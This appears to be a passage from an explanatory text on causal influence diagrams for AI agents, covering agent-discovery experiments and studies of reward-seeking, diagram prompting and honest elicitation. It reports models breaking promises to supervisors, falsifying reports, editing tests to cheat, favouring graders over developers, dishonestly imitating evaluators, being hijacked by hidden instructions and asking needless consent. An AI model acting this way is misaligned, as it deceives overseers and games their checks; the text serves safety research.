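The mouse's decision rule responds to both changes, so the decision's mechanism has an incoming arrow from each of the other two mechanisms. These arrows point in the opposite direction to the ordinary ones because the mouse chooses its action for its later effects.

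The experimenter has to make each change in a way that lets the mouse learn about it, for example by keeping the change in place over many trials until the mouse's behaviour settles. Moving the cheese in a single trial would reveal nothing about the decision rule, because the mouse couldn't react in time.

The discovery algorithm then works as follows:

1. Fix every node except one, then vary one of the fixed nodes. If the free node's probabilities change, draw an arrow to it from the node that varied. Repeat this for every pair of nodes, including mechanisms.
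2. Take each arrow between two mechanisms, say from W's to V's. Make W's children ignore W, and keep the arrow as a candidate only if V's mechanism still responds to W's.
3. Make V's children ignore V. If V's mechanism still responds, discard the candidate.
4. For every candidate that remains, label V a decision node and W a value node. Everything else is a chance node.

In the example, the arrow from Cheese's mechanism to Choice's passes both tests. Cheese has no children, so step 2 changes nothing. In step 3, if the experimenter carries the mouse to the right-hand square whatever it chooses, the mouse has no reason to adapt when the cheese moves. The arrow from Position's mechanism fails step 2, because if the mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up, it stops caring how slippery the ice is. Choice is therefore a decision and Cheese is a value node, while Position matters to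 the mouse only as a means of getting cheese.

### What the experiments assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- After every change to a mechanism, each agent chooses optimally in light of it.
- An agent with several equally good decision rules always breaks the tie the same way.
- Only decision nodes adapt for the sake of something downstream.
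- Experimenters can make a node depend on its parents in any deterministic way.
- Each connected group of decisions and value nodes belongs to exactly one agent.

The last assumption fails when a person and a robot share the same utility, in which case the algorithm labels them as one agent. The first two are hard for a trained AI system to meet. A system that has learned badly may not adapt even though it has a goal, and each change to a mechanism may require a new training run. Kenton and colleagues think automatic discovery is most promising where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations, though a modeller can also use the procedure as a thought experiment.

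For example, suppose the delivery vehicle earns one point for arriving on time and one for a low shock reading, and can neither see the traffic nor mute the sensor. It takes the motorway, which earns 1.68 points on average. If engineers retrained it with a sensor that read high on only 2% of back-road trips, the back road would earn 0.95 + 0.98 = 1.93 points, and the vehicle would switch. If they retrained it with unbreakable parcels and left the sensor's readings unchanged, it would stay on the motorway. An investigator who had never seen the reward could conclude that the vehicle aims for a low reading and not for an intact parcel.

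The labels depend on which quantities the investigator includes. If the investigator left Reward out of the model, the algorithm would label Arrival and Reading as value nodes. The algorithm also can't identify a quantity that nobody measured.

### Two published diagrams

Mechanism nodes revealed an ambiguity in the proposal to reward a recommendation system for clicks predicted from a user's original opinions. If engineers fit the prediction model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended posts will change the model and therefore the best recommendations. The system's policy then responds to how users' opinions change, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. If engineers build the model differently, the policy might not respond this way, yet the ordinary diagram is the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust incentive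 tests only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow.

The second case is a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a critic predicts the reward that each action will bring and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Christiano had questioned incentive analysis because a seemingly reasonable diagram of this design treats only the critic as an agent. The critic's objective is accuracy, and no path from its prediction to that objective passes through the outside world. The tests would therefore imply that the system isn't trying to influence the world, although the system as a whole plainly is. The discovery algorithm finds two agents, so tests designed for one agent don't apply. If the whole system is drawn as one decision node, the diagram does show the incentive to influence the world.

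### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

The incentive tests assume that the agent maximises the reward in the diagram, and so does the theorem that an aligned agent chooses what the principal would. Training may not produce such an agent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. It also cites a 2022 argument by Turner that a model can consistently earn high reward without reasoning about reward or representing it internally.

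Friedl and colleagues prove a formal version of the worry. Suppose two utility functions have the same optimal policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere. If a training method might output any agent that is optimal in training, it may output one that pursues the wrong function outside training.

A delivery vehicle trained without a mute switch could learn either to avoid jolts or to keep the reading low, since both aims lead to the same choices. If it later gained the switch, a vehicle that had learned to keep the reading low would mute the sensor and take the back road, while one that had learned to avoid jolts would stay on the motorway. The two vehicles have the same training history, but their diagrams need different value nodes, one with Reading as a parent and the other with Jolts. The vehicle that avoids jolts would be better for the principal, even though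 it failed to learn the reward.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether language models come to pursue reward. They measured how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs change about the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. To change those beliefs, they trained each model further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that described what the grader rewards but never how a model should behave. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted to see.

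Changing beliefs about the grader alone gave ambiguous results, because a model may infer that users or developers want whatever the grader rewards. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature f and the developer prefers the alternative; in the other's, the preferences are reversed. The basic measure is

gap = R(grader prefers f, developer prefers the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, developer prefers f)

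where R is how often the model produces f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps identified the right target in nearly all comparisons. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to that version's weak training.

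They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its work only by breaking the promise. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
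|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, also showed it when averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The gap grew during training when the grader was one of the two parties, but changed little when the conflict was between users, leadership and European law. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents in general. However, the growth was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

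Højmark and colleagues also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had taught them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

### What this means for the value node

Turner argues that training on a reward needn't produce an agent that pursues it, which is compatible with the o3 experiment's finding that training can push a model towards pursuing it. A modeller therefore can't copy the training reward into the value node without evidence, but can't rule it out either. For the late version of o3 on the promise task, the grader's approval is a much better candidate for that node than the developers' wishes, but neither explains most of the early version's behaviour.

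The right value node may also depend on the context. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, since a model might reason about graders when coding but not in ordinary conversation. Their main evidence comes from short programming tasks and one training run, and they can't rule out that some party they didn't test has more influence than the grader.

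The experiment also doesn't show whether a model values approval in itself or seeks it for another purpose, such as to avoid being modified. In a diagram, approval would be a direct parent of the value node in the first case and a means to something else in the second. The experiment resembles the first step of the mouse procedure, except that fine-tuning, rather than experience, changes the beliefs. To complete the second step, researchers would also have to convince the model that approval had no further consequences and check whether it still sought it.

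The distinction would matter once grading stopped, because an agent that sought approval only to avoid modification would have no reason to please graders who could no longer modify it.

### Asking a model to draw its own diagram

A language model can answer questions about what it is doing. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a model drafts a causal influence diagram of its task before it acts. The model adds nodes and arcs by calling functions, and a program checks the result for errors such as cycles. The diagram then goes into the model's prompt as text, with an instruction to reason about the consequences of each action. After each step, the model can revise the diagram to include newly discovered risks.

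In one test, a user asked an agent to share the latest message on a phone, and the message contained a verification code. The model's diagram included a value node called "Privacy Violation", and the agent asked for consent first. With an ordinary safety prompt instead, the agent noted that it shouldn't share sensitive information but shared the message anyway.

Hahm and colleagues tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B. The table gives the share of risky or harmful tasks that GPT-4o refused:

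| Benchmark | Tasks | Existing safety prompt | With a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench | 35 risky tasks on a phone | About 26% | 80% |
| RedCode-Exec | 4,050 cases of harmful code | 31% | 47% |
| AgentHarm | 176 harmful requests | About 74% | 87% |

Even with the diagram, harmful code achieved its purpose in 42% of GPT-4o's RedCode-Exec cases, down from 54%. With the diagram, GPT-4o resisted seven out of ten attempts to hijack it through instructions hidden in messages or posts, compared with one out of ten with the safety prompt. Qwen resisted three out of ten with either method. Some models added incorrect nodes to their diagrams after reading the hidden instructions.

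Revising the diagram mattered most when risks appeared during the task. Without revisions, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 80% to 37% on MobileSafetyBench but barely changed on RedCode-Exec, where the risk was usually visible at the start. The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. It also made agents more cautious with harmless tasks. For example, they asked for consent before reading a text message the user had told them to search.

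These results show that drawing a diagram can make an agent safer, but they are weak evidence that the diagram describes what the model pursues. The researchers instructed the model to look for risks and to label each value node as being about helpfulness or safety, so they supplied much of the objective. The main comparisons also don't separate the effect of drawing the diagram from that of the extra instructions and computation.

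### Can training guarantee an honest answer?

Asking a model about its own objective requires an honest answer. Friedl and colleagues study the more general problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. In their diagram of the weather system, sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of the sunshine, so there is no arc from Sunshine to Reward.

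An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations settle the question. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty. But the reward comes from an evaluator who has only a best guess about the truth, so two utility functions are possible:

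- U is 1 if the system gives the most probable answer in light of its observations, and 0 otherwise.
- Ũ is 1 if the system gives the answer that the evaluator believes, and 0 otherwise.

The theorem that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest system has two main conditions. The first is that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one in some other situation. The second is that the training method might output any agent that is optimal in training. Under these conditions, U and Ũ have the same optimal policies in training, so by the result about two utility functions, the method may output an agent that pursues Ũ.

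For example, an engineer might correctly label every program used to train a code checker. The training record would then be consistent with both a checker that reports flaws honestly and one that imitates the engineer. If a later program has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest checker reports it, while the imitator approves the program.

The result is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose one program in a hundred has a flaw that the engineer always misses but the checker can recognise. An honest checker that makes no mistakes earns 0.99 points per program on average, while one that copies the engineer's judgments earns 1. In a second theorem, Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent that is optimal under such a reward is dishonest, provided that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward.

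The framework covers only questions about the values of variables, and assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. A question such as "what are you trying to achieve?" may meet neither condition. Relaxing the assumption of shared variables would probably make the problem harder, since it may be unclear what an honest answer means when the system has no equivalent of the concept in the question.

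The theorem leaves developers several options besides basing feedback on a system's internal workings. They may find ways to observe directly what they could previously only infer. They can also test a finished system in situations where they know the truth but the evaluator would get it wrong. A related test uses contrastive beliefs, which separate what the grader rewards from what the developers want.

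### Analysing a graph and testing behaviour

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, objects that incentive analysis with causal influence diagrams is only descriptive. An analyst can work out from a graph which incentives it admits, but doesn't measure whether a running system responds to them. Su instead proposes building incentives into personal AI agents that work for the same user over long periods. A promised bonus, for instance, counts as an incentive only if it enters into the agent's decision and changes what the agent does.

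The criticism is justified for the original tests, which are theorems about optimal policies in a given graph, but less so for the wider literature. Kenton and colleagues derive the graph from experiments, and Højmark and colleagues measure how models respond to changed beliefs about reward.

Su's experiment used two language models and 60 tasks with checkable results, for 240 runs. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that changed the resources available to the agent raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100% (p = 0.008), at 4.8 times the cost. In Su's framework, these resources include the choice of model and the amount of computation. Changing either could improve results without changing what the agent is trying to achieve, so the second finding is weak evidence that the agent responds to incentives. Su's evidence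 about long working relationships comes from a simulation.

Engineers could test a graph's prediction directly by changing one arrow and observing the agent's choice. For example, they could train one delivery vehicle with a switch that mutes its sensor and another with a switch that does nothing. A vehicle that maximises the simple reward would take the back road with the sensor muted in the first case, earning 1.95 points, and the motorway in the second, earning 1.68. A vehicle that had learned to avoid jolts would take the motorway in both cases.
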